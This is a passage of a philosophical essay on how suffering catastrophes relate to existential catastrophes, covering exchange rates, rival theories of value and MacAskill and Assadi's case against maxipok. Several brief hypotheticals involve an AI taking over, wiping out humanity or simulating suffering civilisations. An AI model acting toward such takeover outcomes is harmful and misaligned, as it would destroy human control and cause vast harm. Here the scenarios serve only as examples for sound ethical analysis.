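| From the 2020s onwards | 60 | −40 | 0.6 |
| From 2200 onwards | 59 | 59 | 0.59 |

The torture reduces the expected value of the future by 100 units, whereas immediate extinction would reduce it by only 60. Under a definition based on expected value alone, the torture is therefore an existential catastrophe. Greaves requires a permanent loss to exclude such cases, but "permanent" can be read in two ways.

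On one reading, the period we assess always begins in the 2020s. It will always be true, even in 2300, that the sadist destroyed a large fraction of the value expected from the 2020s onwards, so the loss is permanent.

On the other reading, a loss is permanent if, at every later date, a large fraction of the expected value *from then on* is missing. Under the dictatorship, 99 per cent is missing at every date. After the torture, nothing is missing from 2200 onwards, so the loss is not permanent.

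Greaves sets out both readings in a footnote. Only the second suits her purpose, because every loss is permanent under the first. If someone loses a day to a headache, it will always be true that they lost that day.

On the second reading, the torture could last much longer without being an existential catastrophe. Even a million years of it would be a temporary loss if a far longer flourishing future followed. The condition depends on what remains afterwards, so it can exclude long episodes as well as brief ones.

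The permanence condition also has a drawback, which is that it can exclude events worse than extinction. Greaves's natural starting point was that an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. With the condition added, extinction qualifies with a loss of 60 units, but the torture doesn't, even though its loss is 100. Focusing on realistic dangers, as Greaves wants to, is a reasonable way to choose a working definition, but an event outside the resulting category isn't necessarily less bad than those inside it.

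The case is a counterexample to the second premise on any definition that requires a permanent loss of this kind. The suffering is astronomical in scale and about as severe as suffering can be, but humanity still has nearly all of its prospects in 2200. The mixed future is also a counterexample, because too little of the value is lost even though the suffering may last forever.

The next table compares the two cases under different standards. It assumes that the exchange rate is 1, that the expected value beforehand is 60, and that nobody can help the victims in the mixed future.

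| What makes an event an existential catastrophe | Mixed future | Short-lived astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out early | no | no |
| Humanity permanently loses most of its potential | no | no |
| Humanity can never recover its full potential | yes | no |
| Nothing close to the best future is still possible | yes | no, judged from 2200 onwards |
| A large fraction of expected value is lost | no | yes |
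| A large fraction of expected value is permanently lost | no | no with a moving start date, yes with a fixed one |

One could save the subset claim by narrowing the definition of suffering risk, though this would leave out the mixed future. Some people already use the term only for suffering that makes the whole future worse than nothing. If we also require that the suffering continue for the rest of humanity's future, a suffering catastrophe would destroy all the net value humanity could have had, and so would be an existential catastrophe, provided humanity had something of value to lose.

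### Losses greater than extinction

Now take a future that everyone in this debate would call both an existential catastrophe and a suffering catastrophe. It is hellish and permanent, and its net value is −200. If the expected value was 60 beforehand, the loss is 60 − (−200) = 260 units. Greaves measures this against the loss from immediate, painless extinction, which is 60 − 0 = 60 units. The ratio is

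260 / 60 ≈ 4.3.

The hellish future therefore destroys about 430 per cent of the expected value of humanity's future. The loss can exceed 100 per cent, just as investors who trade with borrowed money can lose more than they put in, because the hellish future is far worse than extinction, which would only reduce the value of humanity's future to zero.

| Event | Expected value afterwards | Loss | Compared with extinction |
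|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | 0.6 | 59.4 | 99% |
| Immediate extinction | 0 | 60 | 100% |
| Permanent hellish future | −200 | 260 | 433% |

Greaves's definition sets a minimum for the loss but no maximum, so it gives all three events the same label. Definitions based on lost potential make the difference even harder to see, because humanity loses all its potential whether it goes extinct or is trapped in hell.

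Even without extinction, the label "existential risk" covers a broad range of outcomes in the examples from ignoranceprior and colleagues. In one, an AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits humanity's growth but causes no immense suffering. In another, an AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering.

The same probability of existential catastrophe can therefore correspond to very different expected losses. Suppose the probability is 5 per cent. If the only danger is extinction, the expected loss is 0.05 × 60 = 3 units. If the only danger is the hellish future, it is 0.05 × 260 = 13 units. If 4 percentage points come from extinction and 1 from the hellish future, the expected loss is 2.4 + 2.6 = 5 units, and the hellish future accounts for more than half of that loss with only a fifth of the probability.

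The gap widens as the exchange rate rises. If the hellish future contains no value and 200 units of disvalue, its net value at an exchange rate of 2 is −400. If the earlier expected value of 60 came only from futures without suffering, that value stays the same and the loss is 460, almost eight times the loss from extinction.

Daniel's title makes two claims, that suffering risks are existential risks and that they are the worst ones. The hellish future fits both claims, but at an exchange rate of 1 the mixed future fits neither, because it is far better than an empty universe. Losses from suffering catastrophes can range from much smaller than the loss from extinction to many times larger, so "worst" describes only some of them.

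### Extinction as a suffering risk

Whether existential risks are a kind of suffering risk depends partly on what "extinction" means. Knutsson distinguishes the process of dying out from the condition of having died out. The process may involve a great deal of suffering, but nobody is left to suffer afterwards, so one can consistently think that the process is bad and the condition isn't. Knutsson also notes that a voluntary extinction without any suffering might be morally very different from an involuntary one.

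Knutsson regards each death in an extinction as a "personal disaster", meaning a disaster for the individual who dies. If billions of people die, there are billions of personal disasters. But if a species has dwindled to one member, that member's death completes the extinction and adds only one more personal disaster. Knutsson also mentions that deaths in an extinction would cause less misery than other deaths in one respect, since there would be no survivors to mourn.

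The deaths of everyone alive today would fall far short of the threshold for a suffering catastrophe, but the deaths of a much larger population could reach it. Suppose humanity spread through space, grew to 10<sup>20</sup> people, and then died out in agony. That would be a billion times as many painful deaths as there have been human deaths so far. The extinction itself could then be a suffering catastrophe, even if no one was left to suffer afterwards.

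Extinction and suffering could also share a cause. In another example from ignoranceprior and colleagues, an AI wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. The AI's takeover brings about both the extinction and the simulations. But the extinction need not bring about the suffering, because the AI might run the same simulations if it kept a few humans alive. We can reasonably call the takeover a suffering risk, but we would have to show that survivors could have stopped the AI before calling the extinction one. Aird's speculative case of distant animals that humanity might have rescued raises the same question of whether extinction "brings about" suffering that it only leaves in place.

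Knutsson regards suffering risks as risks of very large numbers of personal disasters, if personal disasters are understood broadly enough. He thinks the deaths and suffering in an extinction matter in the same way, but that the absence of future happiness is not a disaster. His approach suggests that extinction is bad in the same way as a suffering catastrophe, but less bad. People who value the future that extinction would prevent will reject this view.

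### Reasons for separate names

Separate names for the two categories are useful in practice, even when one event belongs to both. Althaus and Gloor complained that the common use of "existential risk" for extinction alone leaves out how good the future would be. People who take the term to mean only extinction won't think of suffering, even if the official definition includes it.

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum worried that this lets writers include suffering risks when they explain why existential risk matters, and then discuss only extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Someone who cares mainly about suffering might then support their work under a false impression of what it would achieve. The contributor thought pointing to the formal definition would not solve this.

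The two risks can also call for different measures. Daniel gives the deliberately simple example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction, because the AI could wipe out humanity long before then, but it would prevent suffering from lasting longer than that. Disaster shelters, by contrast, may make humanity more likely to survive, but to a first approximation they don't change how good or bad the future will be if it does.

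Presenting suffering risks as existential risks, as Daniel did for an audience new to the subject, still has some merit. His listeners could start from a concept that many of them already knew, and the comparison with extinction made clear that some outcomes would be worse. The classification is misleading only when it implies that all suffering risks are existential risks, rather than some of them.

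A more specific term might describe the overlap without that mistake. Another Forum participant suggested "hellish existential catastrophe". Althaus and Gloor report that Bostrom has used "hyper-existential catastrophe", and ignoranceprior and colleagues describe hyperexistential risk as the risk of "fates worse than death" on an astronomical scale.

According to the current version of the entry, arguably all suffering risks are hyperexistential. An earlier version denied this, using the example of a universe filled with mildly unhappy experiences, which would be an s-risk but very likely not worse than death. That example no longer applies, because the current version defines s-risks by *intense* suffering. But the mixed future is still a difficulty, because a quarter of its universe may contain fates worse than death even though, at an exchange rate of 1, the universe as a whole is much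 better than an empty one.

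## How the verdicts depend on a theory of value

Most of the verdicts so far assume an exchange rate of 1. The mixed future has 75 units of value and 25 of disvalue, so its net value at an exchange rate of k is 75 − 25k. At k = 1 that is 50, which is above the existential threshold of 10, so the mixed future is only a suffering catastrophe. At k = 2.6 the net value is 10, and at any higher rate the mixed future is an existential catastrophe too. Above k = 3 it is worse than an empty universe.

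| k | Flourishing future (100, 1) | Mixed future (75, 25) | Permanent tyranny (5, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 50 | −35 |
| 2.6 | 97.4 | 10 | −99 |
| 3 | 97 | 0 | −115 |
| 10 | 90 | −175 | −395 |
| 100 | 0 | −2,425 | −3,995 |

A future (P, D) reaches the threshold at k = (P − 10)/D. The flourishing future becomes an existential catastrophe only when k exceeds 90. The tyranny contains so little value that it is an existential catastrophe even at k = 0, so its suffering doesn't affect the verdict. The suffering verdicts don't depend on k, so two people who disagree about the exchange rate can still agree about which futures are suffering catastrophes.

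But k can't represent every disagreement about value. Some philosophers think that nothing has positive value, and others think that people who are never born lose nothing.

### Totalism

Under totalism, early extinction is a disaster if future lives would be good on the whole. Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that, on this view, each additional good life improves the outcome by the same amount, however many people already exist. Anything else that keeps total welfare far below what it could have been is also an existential catastrophe, even if nobody alive is badly off.

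The standard objection to totalism is Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that, for any population with excellent lives, totalists must prefer some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose a billion people could each have a lifetime welfare of 100, or two trillion could each have a lifetime welfare of 1. The larger population has twenty times the total welfare. If a civilisation permanently changed from the larger population to the smaller one, it would lose 95 per cent of its total welfare, so a totalist would have to call the change an existential catastrophe.

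Critical-level utilitarians avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. With a critical level of 2, each of the two trillion people counts as −1 and each of the billion as 98. But on this view, a future full of mildly pleasant lives is worse than extinction, even if nobody in it suffers. It would be an existential catastrophe but not a suffering catastrophe.

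### Suffering-focused views that grant positive value

Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, call views "weak negative" if they hold that happiness has some value but reducing suffering generally matters most. A finite k well above 1 is one way to represent such a view.

Their argument for giving suffering priority is largely about urgency. Relieving someone's starvation is urgent, but giving more intense pleasure to someone whose life is free of problems doesn't seem to be. People use the word "emergency" for severe suffering and other serious harms, but hardly ever for a missed chance to create happiness. Severe suffering also has a victim, who may deny that other people's pleasures make up for it, whereas no one exists to complain if an additional happy person is never created.

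A totalist can reply that urgency is a reason to help some people before others but doesn't determine how many happy lives would compensate for a miserable one. The urgency argument supports a k above 1, but not any particular value.

Whether extinction would be a loss depends on the size of k. In the earlier example, the flourishing future has a 50 per cent chance, the mixed future and the empty universe have 20 per cent each, and the tyranny has 10 per cent. The future then has an expected 65.5 units of value and 9.5 of disvalue, so extinction would be a loss as long as k is below about 6.9. Someone who gives suffering five times the weight of happiness (k = 5) would still want to prevent extinction, but would value the future at only 18 units, compared with 56 at k = 1.

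In *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, Vinding (2020) challenges the idea that there is an exchange rate between pleasure and suffering. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for pleasure to outweigh suffering, or what could justify the claim that it does.

Mogensen argues that no amount of happiness can compensate for a large population in agony. If any two populations are comparable, the argument also implies that no number of happy people can compensate for one person in torment. This is because, if a million tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones, a single tortured life must be too. Otherwise, one tortured life would be no worse than some number n of mildly bad ones. Repeating the exchange a million times, a million tortured lives would be no worse than a million times n mildly bad ones, which contradicts the premise.

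Somebody will almost certainly live such a life, so it would apparently be better if no one else were ever born. Mogensen considers this the view's greatest drawback. Crisp, in the New Statesman (2021), describes a similar implication, that the best outcome would be an asteroid strike that caused immediate extinction.

Mogensen gives two reasons why the objection is weaker than it looks. First, one could reserve the special status for torment so extreme that it may never occur. Second, the view is only about which outcomes are better, so people might still have independent reasons to preserve humanity. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* replies that the objection assumes extinction is bad, which one can reasonably dispute, especially if people die out because they choose not to have children.

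Many readers of Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, sympathise with the citizens who leave. This may seem to support the view, but Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child, since leaving avoids complicity without helping the child. If the child lived in a distant country and the city gained nothing from its suffering, Mogensen would no longer feel that the city's happiness was too small to compensate, even if rescuing the child meant destroying the city. He notes that Jamie Mayerfeld's intuition is different.

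### Views on which nothing has positive value

Knutsson and Vinding also find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. They regard empty space as free of problems, much as Knutsson regards the lifeless planet. They likewise see lives as either flawed or flawless, with no level above flawless. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) discusses a wider family of such views. In all of them, creating something good can never by itself counterbalance suffering elsewhere.

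An obvious objection to the view that nothing is better than a flawless state is that joy seems to be more than the absence of trouble. On this view, a life of constant delight is no better for a person than one of perfect calm. Knutsson and Vinding accept that people feel excitement and amusement, but deny that these experiences are a positive counterpart to suffering. They treat "this feels great" as shorthand for a comparison with something worse.

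If nothing has positive value, the extinction of all sentient life would destroy no value, although the deaths themselves might be bad. If the term "existential catastrophe" still has a use on this view, it would have to mean an event that creates a vast amount of disvalue. If suffering is also the only disvalue, existential catastrophes and suffering catastrophes are the same thing.

Critics often object that such a view favours killing everyone. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill all human beings instantly and painlessly, and argued that anyone who wanted only to minimise suffering should use it. Mogensen points out that other animals would remain and might go on suffering. At most, the aim supports the extinction of everything that can suffer, and human extinction only as part of that. Knutsson and Vinding add that a person can hold that nothing is good and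 still think that destruction is wrong or bad for its victims. In an essay on the idea of an empty world, Knutsson accepts arguments for voluntary childlessness but rejects violence.

### Person-affecting views

The main argument for person-affecting views is that extinction deprives the people who die of the rest of their lives but doesn't deprive the unborn of anything, because they never exist. Many people who hold such views accept the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse.

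The asymmetry seems to favour extinction. The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines people who can let humanity die out by having no children. If they do have children, a few of their descendants will surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, that misery is a reason not to continue, and it can't be outweighed by the happiness of the other descendants because that happiness has no weight.

Mogensen thinks this argument fails, because it assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. He uses an example with three people, in which the numbers are their lifetime welfare:

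| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Outcome B adds two people to outcome A, Beom-seok and Csaba, both with lives worth living. According to the asymmetry, this means A is not better than B. Outcome C adds the same two people, but Beom-seok's life is miserable and Csaba's is happier than in B. C seems better than B, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which the asymmetry rules out. So A is not better than C, even though C adds a miserable life. Adding happy lives can therefore cancel out the badness of adding miserable ones, without being good itself.

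Adding happy people can also cancel out something good. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first, Afryea lives alone at welfare level 5. In the second, she lives at 6 and Beom-seok lives at 1. In the third, both live at 5. The asymmetry implies that the third outcome is not better than the first. The third is better than the second, because welfare is equal and the total is higher. So the second can't be better than the first, even though Afryea gains and Beom-seok's life is worth living. By the same reasoning, adding billions of happy people could cancel out whatever else is good about humanity's survival.

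Extinction may then be neither better nor worse than survival, nor equally good. If so, the expected loss from extinction has no numerical value, and Greaves's inequality has no threshold. A permanent tyranny in which most people are miserable could still be a catastrophe. But if its subjects' lives were barely worth living, and different people would have been born without it, it would be hard to say for whom it was worse.

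David Benatar draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar asymmetry within a single life. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm for anyone who will suffer at all. Mogensen objects that Benatar's view makes a life of mild, painless pleasure no better or worse than never existing. A life with great happiness in one period and slight pain in another seems better than the mild life, and if it is, it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this result, Benatar would apparently have to deny that a person could ever benefit from accepting some pain for greater happiness later.

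Many people still feel that extinction would be the worst possible outcome. Roberts (2025) argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* that Jeff McMahan's explanation of this feeling is incomplete because it relies on a critical point that nobody has yet established. Johann Frick suggests that people should preserve humanity because it is valuable in itself, like a great painting, rather than for the sake of future happiness. Mogensen doubts that this is enough, since humanity is capable of great evil and anyone who wants to preserve valuable things must also count the many species it has wiped out. Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong humanity's existence will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably favour ending it eventually.

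### Humanity's harm to animals

A totalist can also think that human extinction would be an improvement, because of the suffering humans cause other animals. Todd May takes this possibility seriously. Mogensen quotes his complaint that there "is just too much torment wreaked upon too many animals", and that it shows every sign of continuing and probably growing.

Mogensen cites an average decline of 28 per cent in the numbers of wild land vertebrates over forty years. This decline counts against humanity if the missing animals would have had good lives, and in its favour if their lives would have been bad. But human survival might increase the number of wild animals in the very long run, since only advanced technology could protect life on Earth from the brightening Sun in about a billion years.

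Farm animals are a simpler case, at least if their lives are bad. American farms alone produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007. Some writers think broilers have the most wretched lives of all farm animals, but the economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk conclude that broiler farms do not cause large-scale suffering. They note that the birds have enough food and water and that only about 5 per cent die before slaughter.

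Mogensen describes a way to defend human survival even if broilers' lives are slightly worse than nothing. Each life gets two numbers, the first for higher goods such as autonomy, art and scientific understanding, and the second for ordinary pleasure and pain. We total each number separately across all lives and compare the second totals only if the first are tied. Suppose a good human life is (10, 3) and a broiler's life is (0, −2). One human life and a billion broilers add up to (10, −1,999,999,997), which is still better than (0, 0). But one such human life could then justify any number of slightly miserable chickens. May could fairly object that this puts human achievements beyond any comparison with the harm to animals.

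If he is right about the balance, human extinction would be better than the future we should expect, but it might still be worse than the best future humans could bring about, such as one where they stop farming animals and keep everything good in their own lives. Extinction would therefore still be an existential catastrophe under a definition based on the best possible future, and continuing present farming permanently might be one too.

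### When extinction would be an improvement

Greaves's inequality does not work for people who think that extinction would be an improvement. Let L be the expected loss from an event and B the expected loss from humanity's immediate, painless extinction. The event is an existential catastrophe if

L > αB.

Now suppose extinction would raise expected value, so B is negative. For an event that changes nothing, L is 0, which is greater than the negative number αB, so the event is an existential catastrophe. For extinction, L equals B. Since α is less than 1, αB is closer to zero than B, so B is less than αB and extinction is not an existential catastrophe.

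In the earlier example, the expected value of the future is 65.5 − 9.5k. The table takes α to be 0.9.

| k | B | αB | Is extinction an existential catastrophe? | Is an event that changes nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 50.4 | yes | no |
| 5 | 18 | 16.2 | yes | no |
| 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | yes | no |
| 10 | −29.5 | −26.55 | no | yes |

At k = 10, the definition would count dropping a teacup as an existential catastrophe. It would also count a peace treaty that raised expected value by 20 units, because any event that improves things by less than 26.55 units qualifies. The problem already appears at k = 6.8, where a loss of less than one unit is enough. Ignoring the threshold's minus sign wouldn't fix this, because trivial losses would still qualify whenever extinction was close to neutral.

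Greaves accepts that one would then probably need a different benchmark, but leaves open what it should be, since that depends on why extinction isn't bad. For people worried about animals, she suggests basing the benchmark only on the value of human lives.

Suppose that the expected value of future human lives is 60 units, that humans will cause animals 90 units of disvalue, and that k is 1. Extinction would then be an improvement of 30 units. If we use only the 60 units as the benchmark, the threshold is 54 units. A dictatorship that destroyed 59.4 units of human value and left the animals as they were would be an existential catastrophe, while extinction and the teacup would not.

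This benchmark won't help someone who thinks human lives have no positive value. They could instead set the threshold at a fixed amount of disvalue, but that would in effect be a definition of suffering catastrophe.

Bostrom's definition avoids the problem because he counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, whatever the value of k, and never counts dropping a teacup as one. The value of k matters only for his evaluative categories, such as flawed realisation. The drawback is that calling an event an existential catastrophe no longer shows that it is bad.

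### Being unsure which theory is right

Few people can be certain about any of these theories. According to Mogensen, the dominant approach among philosophers who account for this uncertainty is to average the theories' valuations, weighting each by one's confidence in that theory.

He points out that the average tends to be pessimistic. For example, the critical level could plausibly be zero or positive, but he knows of no plausible theory of this kind that makes it negative. Someone with 75 per cent confidence in totalism and 25 per cent in a critical level of 8 would behave as if the critical level were 2. The same seems to apply to k, since many philosophers defend values above 1 and hardly anyone defends values below 1.

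But the average can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose you are equally confident in k = 1 and k = 5. If a unit of value matters equally on both theories, the net values of a future are P − D and P − 5D. Their average is P − 3D, which makes the mixed future worth 0 and therefore an existential catastrophe. But we could instead assume that a unit of disvalue matters equally on both theories. The second theory's net value then becomes P/5 − D, which ranks every future exactly as before. The average is now 0.6P − D, so the mixed future is worth 20, a third of the reference future's 60, and is no longer an existential catastrophe.

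Mogensen discusses a proposal to rescale theories so that each has equal influence, but the result can depend on which options one includes when rescaling.

It may be more useful to check which verdicts stay the same under different theories of value. The table compares three futures. It assumes that the suffering in the mixed future and in the tyranny is concentrated in lives that are not worth living.

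| Theory | Empty universe | Mixed future | Permanent tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism, k = 1 | loses all the possible value | loses half of it | worse than an empty universe |
| Suffering-focused, k = 5 | loses all the possible value | worse than an empty universe | far worse than an empty universe |
| Nothing has positive value | loses nothing | worse than an empty universe | worse than an empty universe |
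| Person-affecting, with the asymmetry | no loss to the unborn | may be neither better nor worse than an empty universe | very bad for its many victims |
| Totalism, with great harm to animals | better than the expected future, worse than the best | depends on whether the figures include animals | worse than an empty universe, unless it greatly reduces harm to animals |

The tyranny is a terrible outcome on nearly every theory, so someone unsure which theory is right can call it both an existential and a suffering catastrophe with some confidence. They can call extinction an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense without deciding whether it would be bad, if they say they are using his definition. They can call the mixed future a suffering catastrophe without qualification, but an existential catastrophe only at exchange rates above 2.6.

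## What the categories tell us to do

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule *maxipok*. In a 2003 paper he had argued that for totalist utilitarians who are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

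Maxipok sorts futures into only two groups, OK outcomes and catastrophes. At an exchange rate of 1, the flourishing future (net value 99) and the mixed future (50) are OK outcomes, while the empty universe (0) and the permanent tyranny (−35) are catastrophes. Turning the mixed future into the flourishing one would gain 49 units, and turning the tyranny into the empty universe would gain 35, but maxipok gives no reason to do either.

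Bostrom wrote in 2013 that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. It is less useful if many futures in between are about equally plausible.

He was replying to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who accepts that the far future is overwhelmingly important because of the number of people who may live in it, but denies that existential risk must therefore come first. Beckstead thinks people should care most about "trajectory changes", which include small but lasting changes in how civilisation develops as well as drastic ones.

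In a later essay, Beckstead argues that such changes matter even to people who see no value in adding happy people to the world. In an example he borrows from Parfit, a community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more. Nearly everyone thinks the community should have conserved its resources. If conservation would improve the lives of a hundred times as many people, it seems a hundred times as important. This reasoning supports improving the lives of a vast future population, whether or not a larger population is better in itself, and it applies to relieving suffering as much as to adding happiness.

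### A safer but worse world

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi argue directly against maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. They imagine that advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. In this scenario, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and tighten control over citizens, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at every future time.

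If humanity's survival without the world government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government. On these figures, the government would increase expected value only if the initial risk of extinction were above 5 per cent.

MacAskill and Assadi divide the impact of an action into two parts:

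(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the action, and b is a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it.
- P<sub>x</sub> and P<sub>b</sub> are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe with the action and without it. (They are unrelated to the P on the value–disvalue plane.)
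- K<sub>x</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> are the expected values of the future, with the action and without it, if no catastrophe happens. (They are unrelated to the exchange rate k.)

The first part is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. The world government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so its overall impact is −0.04.

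They use these terms to state maxipok more exactly. In the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill similarly separates the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value from the expected value of the future if we do. If the chance is 80 per cent and a surviving civilisation could expect to achieve 10 per cent of the possible value, the product is 8 per cent. Removing all the risk would raise it only to 10 per cent, while making every surviving civilisation ideal would raise it to 80 per cent. These figures don't measure how much people could do to change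 either factor.

### Is the future all or nothing?

Maxipok would still be a good rule if trajectory impacts were always small. The main reason to think they are is the thesis that, whatever people do, the value of the future will almost certainly be close to either zero or some high positive amount. MacAskill and Assadi call this *Dichotomy*. If the differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two, nearly all the good anyone can do comes from avoiding the lower cluster. MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy and reject them all.

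The first is that civilisations above some moral threshold might all become nearly ideal. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best course. If so, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might be bound to reach 90 per cent eventually.

MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator who rules the world permanently. He might learn what is valuable and not care, or avoid learning it so that his aims would not change. A subtler version of the defence is that people soon satisfy their selfish wants but can always do more good, so a rich enough civilisation would spend almost everything on doing good, even if its members cared about it only slightly. But some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. People may also be wrong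 about what is good and fill the cosmos with temples to their god.

A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replied that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should come to agree as they share what they know. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work if one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows. Agreement therefore depends on the people in charge being unusually open-minded, which we can't take for granted.

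The second defence is that there may be an upper limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people living at peace, with little suffering among animals or machines. Hardly anyone would give this up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction, which suggests that the utopia has a good share of all possible value. If the limit is low, most decent futures will be close to it and so about equally good. But the limit can't be so low that the present world is close to it, or there would be little left to gain.

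The defence also needs a limit on how bad a future can be, which is much harder to believe in. The opposite of the utopia is a "common-sense infernotopia", in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. Suppose this future is certain unless we build a machine that has probability p of painlessly ending civilisation before the pain begins, and otherwise makes the infernotopia ten times as large. If ten times as many victims are ten times as bad, we should build the machine only if p is above 90 per cent. (The paper prints the condition as p below 0.1, but 1 − p, the chance of the larger infernotopia, must be below 0.1.) Someone who finds this reasonable however large the infernotopia is thinks that badness has no limit.

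In that case the values of bad futures don't cluster anywhere, and making a very bad future somewhat less bad could be the best thing to do. About 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach. If a utopia around one star is already near the upper limit of value, a hell around all of them would be over 10<sup>22</sup> times as far below zero as the limit is above it. The view would then favour extinction if the probability of hell were greater than one in 10<sup>22</sup>, because humanity's survival would be bad in expectation.

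One reader of the summary doubted that there would ever be many lives worse than nothing, because people who would rather die could end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. But this argument applies only to victims who understand their situation and are free to act, which excludes farm animals and Greta, the copied mind in Daniel's example.

The third defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it are worth much. MacAskill and Assadi call this unknown best use "valorium". They take the claim to mean, roughly, that other valuable uses of resources would on average produce less than a thousandth as much value as the near-best ones. The fact that almost all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't support this claim, because people can make valuable arrangements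 deliberately, as car factories make cars even though almost all ways of arranging metal fail to make one.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light or sound grows only with the logarithm of its physical strength, and pleasure may behave similarly.

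People's preferences also count against the claim. Suppose someone could have either ten years as good as the best moments of their life, or three days of the best experience physically possible followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. If that experience were much more than a thousand times as good as those moments, the three days would be worth more, yet few people would be confident in choosing them. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, because human beings did not evolve to be happy and other minds might be capable of far more happiness.

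### Divided resources and uncertainty

Their two general arguments would apply even if one of these defences were sound. One is that different groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. If valorium is all that matters and the groups that produce it control 30 per cent of the resources, the future achieves about 30 per cent of the possible value. The share could be higher or lower, and people could influence it by changing which groups and values are strong when the division happens.

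A reader of *Against Maxipok* thought that division among very many groups would have the opposite effect, because the differences between them would average out. That would be true if the groups' values were independent. If each of 10,000 groups had an independent one-in-two chance of producing valorium, the share that did would almost certainly be within two percentage points of 50 per cent, so surviving civilisations would form a tight cluster. But the groups would all descend from one civilisation, so their values would hardly be independent. A change made before they separated could move the whole cluster, and Dichotomy rules that out.

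The other argument is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or how good the best things are. If we average a distribution that has two peaks with others that do not, the result will usually have a good deal of probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that Dichotomy could still dominate the average despite being improbable, if far more is at stake when it is true. Some ways of comparing stakes across theories do have this result for valorium, but they then give even more weight to a view on which valorium is a hundred times better still, unless that view is at least a hundred times less likely. The same applies to views on which valorium is even better than that, with no obvious place to stop.

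Maxipok could also hold without Dichotomy if nothing except an existential catastrophe had lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by checking itself against stored copies. Star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of space could last. They add that if the effects of everything short of extinction faded, tyrannies would fade too, so people should try only to keep civilisation going.

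In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one reader objected that the paper attacks a stronger claim than Bostrom made. Bostrom calls maxipok at best "a rule of thumb". The reader pointed out that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. This reader preferred a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which *most* lock-ins that move humanity away from the best futures leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. Such lock-ins are themselves existential catastrophes, so maxipok already gives a reason to prevent them. Another reader thought that rival governments could agree not to end the world more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent.

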